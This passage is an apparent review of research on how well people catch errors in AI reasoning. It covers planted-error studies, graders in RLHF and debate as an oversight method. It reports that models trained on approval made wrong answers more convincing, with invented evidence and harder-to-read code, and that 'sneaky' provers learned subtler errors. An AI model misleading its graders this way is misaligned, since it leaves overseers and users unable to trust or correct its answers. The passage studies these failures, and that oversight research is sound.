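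These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A system that invents sources, or cites pages that do not support its claims, might gain credibility without making its errors easier to find. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the answer was wrong, people caught the error 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they did not. Those who opened sources were probably more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

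People looked at evidence much more when it was easier to reach. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. This fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort, although the task also encouraged them to examine the AI's work. Because every participant had access to the evidence, the experiment does not show how many more errors people caught by having it.

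Dual explanations could make an answer easier to check by showing readers where it might be wrong, but this depends on the objections. Palod and colleagues reprint a dual explanation for a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly. Since there was no mistake to identify, the case against the answer consists largely of mistakes that somebody could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong. A reader who knows calculus can see that these objections don't apply, but other readers will find it hard to distinguish them from a real one.

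Si and colleagues had already tried a similar method with ChatGPT, which explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than people who simply read search results. That is also what the cost account would predict, since search results give the reader something independent to compare with the claim, whereas both sides of a dual explanation come from the model. (In a debate, which has separate advocates for the two answers, each advocate has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.)

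Dual explanations would also be less useful with an AI that is usually right, because most of the answers people rejected would be correct. If 2% of the AI's answers were wrong, only about one in thirty rejected answers would be wrong at the rates Palod and colleagues measured.

An explanation can also be phrased as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some received an explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, some received a question that directed them to the same point, and some received no help. Those who received questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups.

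A question may prompt readers to begin a check they could easily have done anyway, but it does not supply knowledge they lack. The logical flaws in this experiment were in the statements themselves, so readers who looked could find them. However, the AI was always right, so the results do not show whether questions help people notice an AI's mistakes. A mistaken AI could ask a question that directs attention to the wrong place. If the customer's assistant asked whether she had considered the cancellation fee, the question would not help her find out that the fee does not exist.

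## Experiments with errors planted in AI reasoning

When people accept a wrong answer from an AI, it is hard to tell whether they read the reasoning and missed the mistake or never examined it. Some researchers therefore take sound AI reasoning, insert an error into one step, and ask readers whether anything is wrong. They can pair the same error with a right or wrong answer, which lets them study how people judge reasoning separately from how they judge answers.

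### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 Americans one photograph with a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

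About a quarter of the reasoning chains were clean, and each of the others had one planted flaw. In a made-up example, a woman leaves a café with another customer's umbrella because it is raining, and a photograph shows her alone. A clean chain might say that the umbrella is not hers, that she has not asked for it, and that taking it is therefore wrong. A chain with an omission would leave out the sentence about not asking. A chain with a contradiction would later say that the owner had agreed. A chain with an invented detail might describe a man in the photograph running after her.

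| Reasoning chain | Readers who reported an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

If readers could not tell flawed chains from clean ones, they would have flagged about 15.5% of both. Even for omissions, the difference between the rates at which they flagged flawed and clean chains is more than five times its standard error. Readers with a d′ of 1.5 would pick out the contradictory chain about 86% of the time when given one clean chain and one with a contradiction. They would pick out a chain with an omission 70% of the time. People judging strangers, where d′ is about 0.2, would pick out a lie over a truth 56% of the time.

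A flag does not prove that the reader found the planted flaw, since some readers also flagged clean chains. If the same share would have objected to a flawed chain for some unrelated reason, then

share who noticed the flaw = (flag rate for flawed chains − flag rate for clean chains) ÷ (1 − flag rate for clean chains)

By this estimate, 28% of readers noticed the omissions, 63% the contradictions and 60% the invented details.

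Ordinary users would probably notice fewer errors than these participants did. Park and colleagues describe their question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny, but the study's first page told participants that they would have to say whether they detected an error. (Professional graders, whom other researchers have tested by planting bugs in code, also know to look for mistakes.) Each participant judged only one reasoning chain, so the d′ values are for the group as a whole. Pooling people with different thresholds for reporting an error usually makes d′ lower than it is for a typical individual.

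Moral questions are also an unusual test, because readers cannot calculate the right verdict. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used school arithmetic instead. Its 125 participants each checked ten AI solutions, most with a planted error such as a wrong operation, a faulty unit conversion or a missing step. People who read the solutions as plain text caught 73.5% of the errors. People who saw the same steps as a diagram caught 85.6% and were slightly faster.

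These detection rates are weak evidence of how well people can tell wrong solutions from correct ones, because 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection were wrong. The diagram may have helped people find errors, or it may only have made them more willing to report one. However, they also had to name the faulty step, which makes guessing harder.

### Why omissions escape

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the photograph. To notice an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and see that it is missing. People routinely leave out what they think is obvious, so readers may fill in the missing step without noticing. In the umbrella example, most readers would assume that the woman had not asked.

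The 39.4% figure may understate how many people noticed that a step was missing. Someone who noticed the gap but thought the step was obvious could reasonably say that the reasoning contained no factual or logical error.

Park and colleagues found that the wording of the question matters a great deal when a language model does the checking:

| Instruction to the model | Omissions flagged | Clean chains flagged | d′ |
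|---|---|---|---|
| Same question as the human readers | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Definitions of the three flaws added | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Told to look for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

Giving the model definitions made it much better at telling chains with omissions from clean ones. Directing it to look for omissions in particular made it catch more of them, but it also reported omissions in half of the clean chains. The 79% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had already used a model with these definitions to screen the chains. They did not give the definitions to human readers.

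Omissions would be especially worrying if they were also common. Six models wrote reasoning about 200 scenarios, and Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check it for the three flaws. They report that omissions were the most common flaw, occurring in roughly 56 to 68% of the reasoning chains.

The ranking is plausible, but the figures are doubtful. In a follow-up test, only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains contained any of the three flaws, so the higher figures may be percentages of the flawed chains only. A checker that flags 20% of clean chains would report a rate close to 23% even if no chain were flawed. Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels, with 92% agreement, so the flagged flaws were probably not all false alarms. But people can disagree about whether a missing step was necessary, and when two model checkers compared clean chains, their results differed mainly on subtle omissions.

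### Agreement with the verdict

Participants who agreed more with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29), as were those who trusted the system more (−0.45). People may not examine reasoning when they like its conclusion. Finding an error could also have made participants agree less, since they answered the question about errors first. Or a generally sceptical person might both report more errors and agree less with an AI.

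Because the researchers decided which chains had flaws and which verdicts were wrong, the experiment offers better evidence than these correlations. Planting a contradiction or an invented detail lowered average agreement by 0.7 or 0.8 points, so flaws do make people agree less. The verdict also affected how many errors people reported. (A "right" verdict here is one that matched the consensus of human annotators.)

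| Reasoning chain | Flagged, right verdict | d′ | Flagged, wrong verdict | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | – | 27% | – |
| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

Readers flagged every kind of chain more often when the verdict was wrong, much as people reject more arguments, valid or not, when they find the conclusion unbelievable. Some of the 27% may have had a good objection, though, because reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict must have gone wrong somewhere, even if nobody planted a flaw in it.

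It is less clear whether people read more carefully when they dislike the verdict. Measured by d′, people were somewhat better at telling flawed chains from clean ones when the verdict was right. But the estimated share who noticed the flaw was higher when the verdict was wrong. For contradictions it was 75% with a wrong verdict and 53% with a right one, and for invented details it was 70% and 49%. The two calculations make different assumptions about how people decide, and yes-or-no answers cannot show which is correct. Each rate also comes from only about 100 readers, so the 4% is about four people, and a few more would have changed d′ considerably.

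Neither calculation suggests that a wrong verdict helped participants notice omissions. Discrimination was lower with a wrong verdict, and the estimated share who noticed the omission was about 28% with a right verdict and 29% with a wrong one.

Readers who missed a flaw rated their agreement at 4.1 out of seven and their trust at 3.1, almost the same as readers of clean chains. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, the reader missed it and gave a rating of at least five for agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other flaws. Another table in the paper gives 35 to 42% for this figure. Even clean chains earned an average trust rating of only 3.2, below the middle of the scale, so the paper's term "blind trust" is too strong for the average reader.

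### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used words like "likely", and confident ones used phrases like "without doubt". All three versions were about the same length.

| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
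| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

In the paper's statistical model, confident wording lowered the log-odds of a reader flagging a chain by 0.49, which multiplies the odds by about 0.61. For a reader with a 60% chance of flagging a chain, confident wording would reduce that chance to about 48%.

The effect looks smaller in the raw averages. The difference between neutral and confident wording is 6.5 points, about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The ten-point difference between hedged and confident wording is a little more than twice its standard error.

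It is also uncertain whether confident wording makes flaws harder to see. The paper says these averages cover the three kinds of flawed chain, but readers flagged about 58% of flawed chains overall, so averages of 40 to 50% make sense only if they also include clean chains. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to flag any chain, flawed or clean (a change in response bias). The paper reports the strongest effect for omissions, and if that effect was larger than the one for clean chains, confident wording also made chains with omissions harder to tell from clean ones.

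Confident wording did not significantly change agreement or trust in this experiment, although people usually find confident speakers more credible. The confident wording seems to have discouraged objections without making the verdict more convincing. A survey measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Someone who accepts a right answer for a bad reason may make mistakes later, like an insurance customer who wrongly learns that a single payment always costs less than several. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an online experiment with 160 people in the United States. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They did six alone, twelve with one of four kinds of help, and six more alone, then described each style in their own words.

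The AI's label was always right. The wrong explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but typical of another style. One explanation of a correct "Georgian" label cited strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which are more typical of Art Deco.

| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
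| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who saw wrong explanations rejected the correct label 14% of the time, hardly more often than people who saw no explanation (12%). Most of them either didn't notice that the explanation did not fit, or noticed but accepted the label anyway. The results don't show which, because nobody asked them to judge the explanations.

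The evidence that people shown incorrect explanations learned the wrong reasons is suggestive at best. They described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only labels (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly less accurately than people who had correct explanations or no help. When they worked alone afterwards, their accuracy was nine points lower than that of people who had seen correct explanations, but not significantly so (p = 0.085). Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) counted that result as support for their prediction in the preprint of the same title, but not in the journal version.

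People who saw correct labels with wrong explanations still improved by 11 points between the first and last tests, so the wrong explanations did not cancel the benefit of the labels. During the main task, participants could also open a correct description of each style with one click, which may have limited the harm. A customer who has only the assistant's explanation would have no correct description to check it against.

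### Finding faults in long reasoning traces

Experiments usually plant errors in short chains of reasoning, such as arithmetic solutions of four to seven steps. A model's reasoning trace can have more than 100 steps and include mistakes that the model later corrects, so a reader who finds an error still has to work out whether it affected the answer.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example reasoning trace. Some started with the model's plan, some looked for key assumptions, and some treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several complained about the trace's length and could not connect conclusions to premises once the model had revised earlier steps. They checked claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

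The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspicious steps and draws the connections between them. On 13 traces, it caught 80% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as wrong, but only 31% of its flags were right, so users still had to decide which flags to believe. Sixteen people tried it on two traces and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group and reported no detection rate, so these ratings do not show that users found more errors than they would have found alone. According to the interviews, users could diagnose a factual error at once when the tool showed them evidence against it, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject.

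One trace answered a question about the New York Yankees' 1977 season. The model first flagged some recalled statistics as uncertain, but later treated them as established without checking them. It also gathered facts about one player, Roy White, then dropped him without making the comparison that the question required. A participant found this omission because the diagram showed a line of reasoning that led nowhere. This is a single case, but it suggests that a diagram can help people notice omissions by making missing connections visible.

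Readers also have trouble telling which steps influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from traces that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. They counted a sentence as an influence on a later one if removing it led the model to write a different sentence at that later point. When 80 university graduates were asked to pick the influential sentence out of four, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

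In one trace, the model wrote that each sprint was 60 metres. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gave this distance, but the influential one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The low score means that someone who finds a faulty sentence cannot easily tell from the text whether the model relied on it. It does not mean that people would miss an arithmetic error in the trace, since the reader's choice still sensibly identifies what justifies the statement.

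Many users never see the full trace. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI interfaces showed summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. Summaries are quicker to read but have to leave out steps, so a reader who notices a missing step cannot tell whether the model skipped it or the summary omitted it.

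## People who grade AI answers, and models trained on their approval

Companies that build AI systems pay people to grade answers, and they train their models on the grades. A reader who accepts a flawed explanation usually harms only herself, but if graders often miss a certain kind of flaw, training can make that flaw more common.

### How training on approval works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

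1. A model answers many questions, and graders rate the answers or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the graders' judgements, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
3. The first model answers more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

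No step compares the answers with the truth, so correctness affects the training only as far as graders notice it. Suppose that a share p of the answers is right, and that graders approve a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If graders never made mistakes, their approval rate would equal the share of answers that are right. Real graders might approve 65% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, overall approval is 55%. A model that learned to answer another 10% of the questions correctly would gain only two percentage points of approval, because 0.1 × (0.65 − 0.45) = 0.02. If it instead learned to sound more convincing, so that graders approved ten percentage points more of both its right and wrong answers, its overall approval would rise by ten points.

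Approval therefore rises faster than correctness when graders are bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the model can become more convincing more easily than more accurate. This also requires the reward model to share the graders' weaknesses. If it has different ones, training may produce answers that score well but people reject at once. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) mention a summarising model that exploited an automatic measure of quality and ended up writing barely readable summaries.

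### Approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on graders' approval makes its wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are now several generations old.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 graders had the passage but only three minutes to decide, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Graders in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

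The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question. The other was general and imitated the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compare answers from two models. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests available. This was meant to imitate the graders, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

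The experiment measured correctness, approval, grading error (how often the graders' verdict was wrong) and approval of outputs that were wrong both before and after training. The last measure keeps the questions the same, so a change in which questions the model gets wrong cannot distort it. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the other measures all rose:

| Task | Rise in approval | Grading error | Approval of wrong outputs |
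|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(Wen and colleagues call the last measure the false positive rate. In the first row, the detection rate fell from 59% to 35%.)

These figures also show whether graders had become readier to approve everything or worse at telling right from wrong. If correctness stays the same, each additional approval of a wrong output raises both approval and error, while each additional approval of a right output raises approval but lowers error. Therefore

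extra approvals of wrong outputs = (rise in approval + rise in error) ÷ 2

For programming, this calculation gives (14.3 + 14.4) ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 points, the entire rise in approval. It gives 8.4 of the 9.4 points with the general reward model, and 10.8 points with the task-specific one. The latter is more than the whole rise, so graders must have approved fewer right answers than before. If graders had only become more willing to approve outputs in general, their approval of right outputs would have risen too. Graders here became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, whereas in most of the experiments with explanations of wrong answers, people's ability to do so hardly changed.

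The graders used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one (558 seconds versus 540), so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the reading graders, depending on the reward model, and for nine of the ten programming graders. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' outputs were correct more often, and people approved wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imitation rewards.

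After training on approval, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs also became harder to read and passed the graders' own tests more often. Contradictions are among the easiest flaws for readers to catch, so wrong answers are harder to detect when a model stops contradicting itself without becoming more accurate.

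### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the program cut off each passage after a few hundred words, about a tenth of the average length. When they used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, it classified 86 to 88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all.

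A reward model without the passage can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a and b in the formula above are almost equal, and the model being trained gets almost no extra reward for a right answer. That model also usually lacked the information to answer correctly. In the reruns by Chandna and colleagues, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

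They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer Llama model. This time both models saw the full passage, and the model being trained had to give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not return, so it seems to have depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

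According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose because real graders often cannot check long documents either. This is a reasonable defence for the reward model, which stood in for a hurried grader. It is less convincing for the model that answered the questions, since an assistant can normally read the document a user asks about. The original paper also presents its set-up as standard practice and does not mention the missing text.

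The human results are still informative, because real graders did approve more wrong answers after the training. They show what can happen when a model is trained to get approval but lacks what it needs to answer correctly. They do not establish that well-run training has the same effect, but the re-examination does not rule out that effect either. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human grading, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing.

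The programming result is less doubtful. The experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions but left the rest intact. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but say they would be surprised if these faults explained most of its effect. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were only ten graders.

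### Answers that are easier to check

When developers already know the right answers, as they do for many mathematics problems, they can reward correctness instead of approval. But rewarding only correctness does not encourage clear explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

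To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained two models against each other over several rounds. In each round, a small model (the verifier) first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model (the prover) then practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a high reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did so. The next verifier trained on these solutions too, which made it harder to fool.

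Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are always right and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Real models only approximate this. The method also worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or far too small.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had the untrained model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

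The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Its ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements. If the result is right, a small model's mistakes are similar enough to people's that training against it can improve honest solutions and also produce errors that people miss.

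*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, and the solutions looked clearer, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

### AI critiques as an aid to graders

Graders might also catch more flaws if another model pointed them out. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that do this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended the method to code with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4.

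Training a critic on human approval could repeat the original problem, because graders may prefer a critique that sounds expert to one that is right. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having contractors insert bugs into programs and describe each bug. The contractors then rated critiques of the same programs, so they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The reviewers wrote fewer comments than the model and were sometimes unfamiliar with a particular software library. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that graders had rated "flawless", which is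 direct evidence that flaws get past the people whose grades train these systems.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques reported more of these along with more real bugs. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false criticisms, largely because they deleted some of its comments. These people could read and run the code. A grader who could not might be no better at judging a false criticism than at judging the answer itself.

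Every program in the main tests contained a known bug, so the results give a detection rate but no false alarm rate for programs without bugs. The contractors also only rated the critiques and did not decide whether to accept the programs. A critic could therefore do well in these tests and still lead graders to reject correct programs.

### Overseers who already trust the model

Graders often know that a model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how knowing this affects people judging answers outside their expertise. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both released by 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that 75% of the answers were right.

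In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, chatted with the model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, although this half did better than the others when the model was wrong.

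Some people did find the model's errors. In 72 cases, they answered correctly even though the model had given the researchers the wrong answer beforehand. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work with a model that makes consistent errors.

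People had much more time in the second study, in which 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened with a later group who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

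Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms several true statements in an answer may become surer of its false conclusion. But hard questions can also mislead people without any AI. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how confident people become in the same wrong answer when they see the AI endorse it and when they don't.

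The study included ten people who researched the questions without AI help. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who saw the AI's answer. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer did harm, but seeing it evidently did not help much.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. The questions did not improve their accuracy (73% versus 74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of them were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction, so better guidance might still help.

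Someone who only wants an answer and cannot check it can sensibly defer to a model that is right 75% of the time. But a grader who defers approves every answer, which is useless for training because it gives the reward model no information about which answers are wrong. Grading this way becomes more tempting as the model becomes more accurate.

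## Debates before human judges

Graders who cannot check an answer themselves might catch more mistakes if another AI had a reason to look for them. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Each side has an opponent, unlike in a dual explanation. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

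### Telling a lie and refuting one

In the simplest debate, two AIs each answer the same question and then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards each AI only for winning, which makes the debate zero-sum. After training, the AI can answer users' questions directly, so users do not have to read any debates.

The proposal depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, an AI trained to win does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie.

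Suppose an AI defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, only one of which is flawed. A judge who has time to check five steps, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of checking the flawed one. If an opponent names the flawed step, she needs to check only that step, however long the argument is.

A dishonest opponent can also object to a sound step, so the judge still has to decide who is right. Debate lets her judge a single step instead of a long argument, which is easier, but this doesn't help if she can't judge that step either. If a second AI told the insurance customer that there is no cancellation fee, she would have two confident claims and no way to choose between them. If it could show her the relevant page of the policy, she could check for herself.

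The honest debater must also be able to carry out the computation its argument requires. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory allowed the honest debater an exponential number of computational steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many.

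Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano raised a more troubling objection in 2020. An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step in the argument for it. If the argument has 100 steps, the honest debater can say only that one of them must be wrong. The dishonest debater can defend each step with confidence, because any particular step is 99% likely to be sound. To the judge, this looks the same as a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument by insisting that it must contain an error. Barnes and Christiano called arguments with such hard-to-find errors obfuscated arguments.

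Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with a new set of rules, called prover–estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without knowing where the error is. The reply is mathematical and depends on assumptions about how the smaller claims support the larger one. It doesn't establish how well people would judge such debates.

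### Early experiments with a visible text

Early experiments used human writers in place of AI debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could always open the story. In some rounds they also saw short quotes picked by the writers, and in others both the quotes and the arguments.

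The judges did best with the story and the quotes but no arguments, and worst with the story alone. Those who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them. About a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments, but this made no difference to their accuracy.

Neither writer had responded to the other, so the researchers suspected that judges needed to see rebuttals. They tested this in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which writers added a counter-argument to each argument. The 16 judges, who were the better-performing half of a group of 32, had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain when unsure.

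| What judges saw besides the story and quotes | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Arguments for both answers | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences were not significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain, the share of wrong answers was practically the same with and without arguments. Two people who rated a sample of the arguments thought those for right answers were better on average, so the truth had some advantage. The judges may have gained nothing from this advantage because they could already get the same information from the story and the quotes.

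### Hidden texts and quotes that judges can trust

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, because a judge who can read it is not much like someone overseeing an AI that knows far more than she does. The debaters could read the story and show her short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, although each extra round lowered her score slightly. Because the stories were fiction, she could rarely guess the answer beforehand.

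The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one of the two answers. The consultant defends the right answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on approval.

The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. They added consultancy several months after the debates began, so the comparison was not fully controlled, though they checked for this as well as they could.

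Debate did not have the same advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing in this experiment. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

A year later, debate also beat consultancy when the advocates were AI models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. They trained 30 human judges and kept the 21 who gave the best explanations and agreed most with the others. These judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate.

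Debate is meant, in theory, to reduce each dispute to a single step, but judges in both experiments read whole debates and weighed everything in them, so the experiments test a looser version of the idea. They also depend on the quotes being genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater who could invent quotes could make up a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. A genuine quote can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence, but an opponent can supply that sentence.

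The contribution of the arguments is less clear. In the 2022 experiments, quotes helped but arguments did not. Neither of the later experiments included judges who saw only the quotes from both sides, so some of the benefit of debate may come from a more balanced selection of evidence. However, the debates by Michael and colleagues revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges did not simply reconstruct it from the quotes.

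Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were only as accurate as judges who just read the finished debate. Questions could help by directing the debaters to whatever the judge is unsure about, but the opposing debater, which has access to the story, may already ask the useful ones.

### Why a lone advocate is harder to judge

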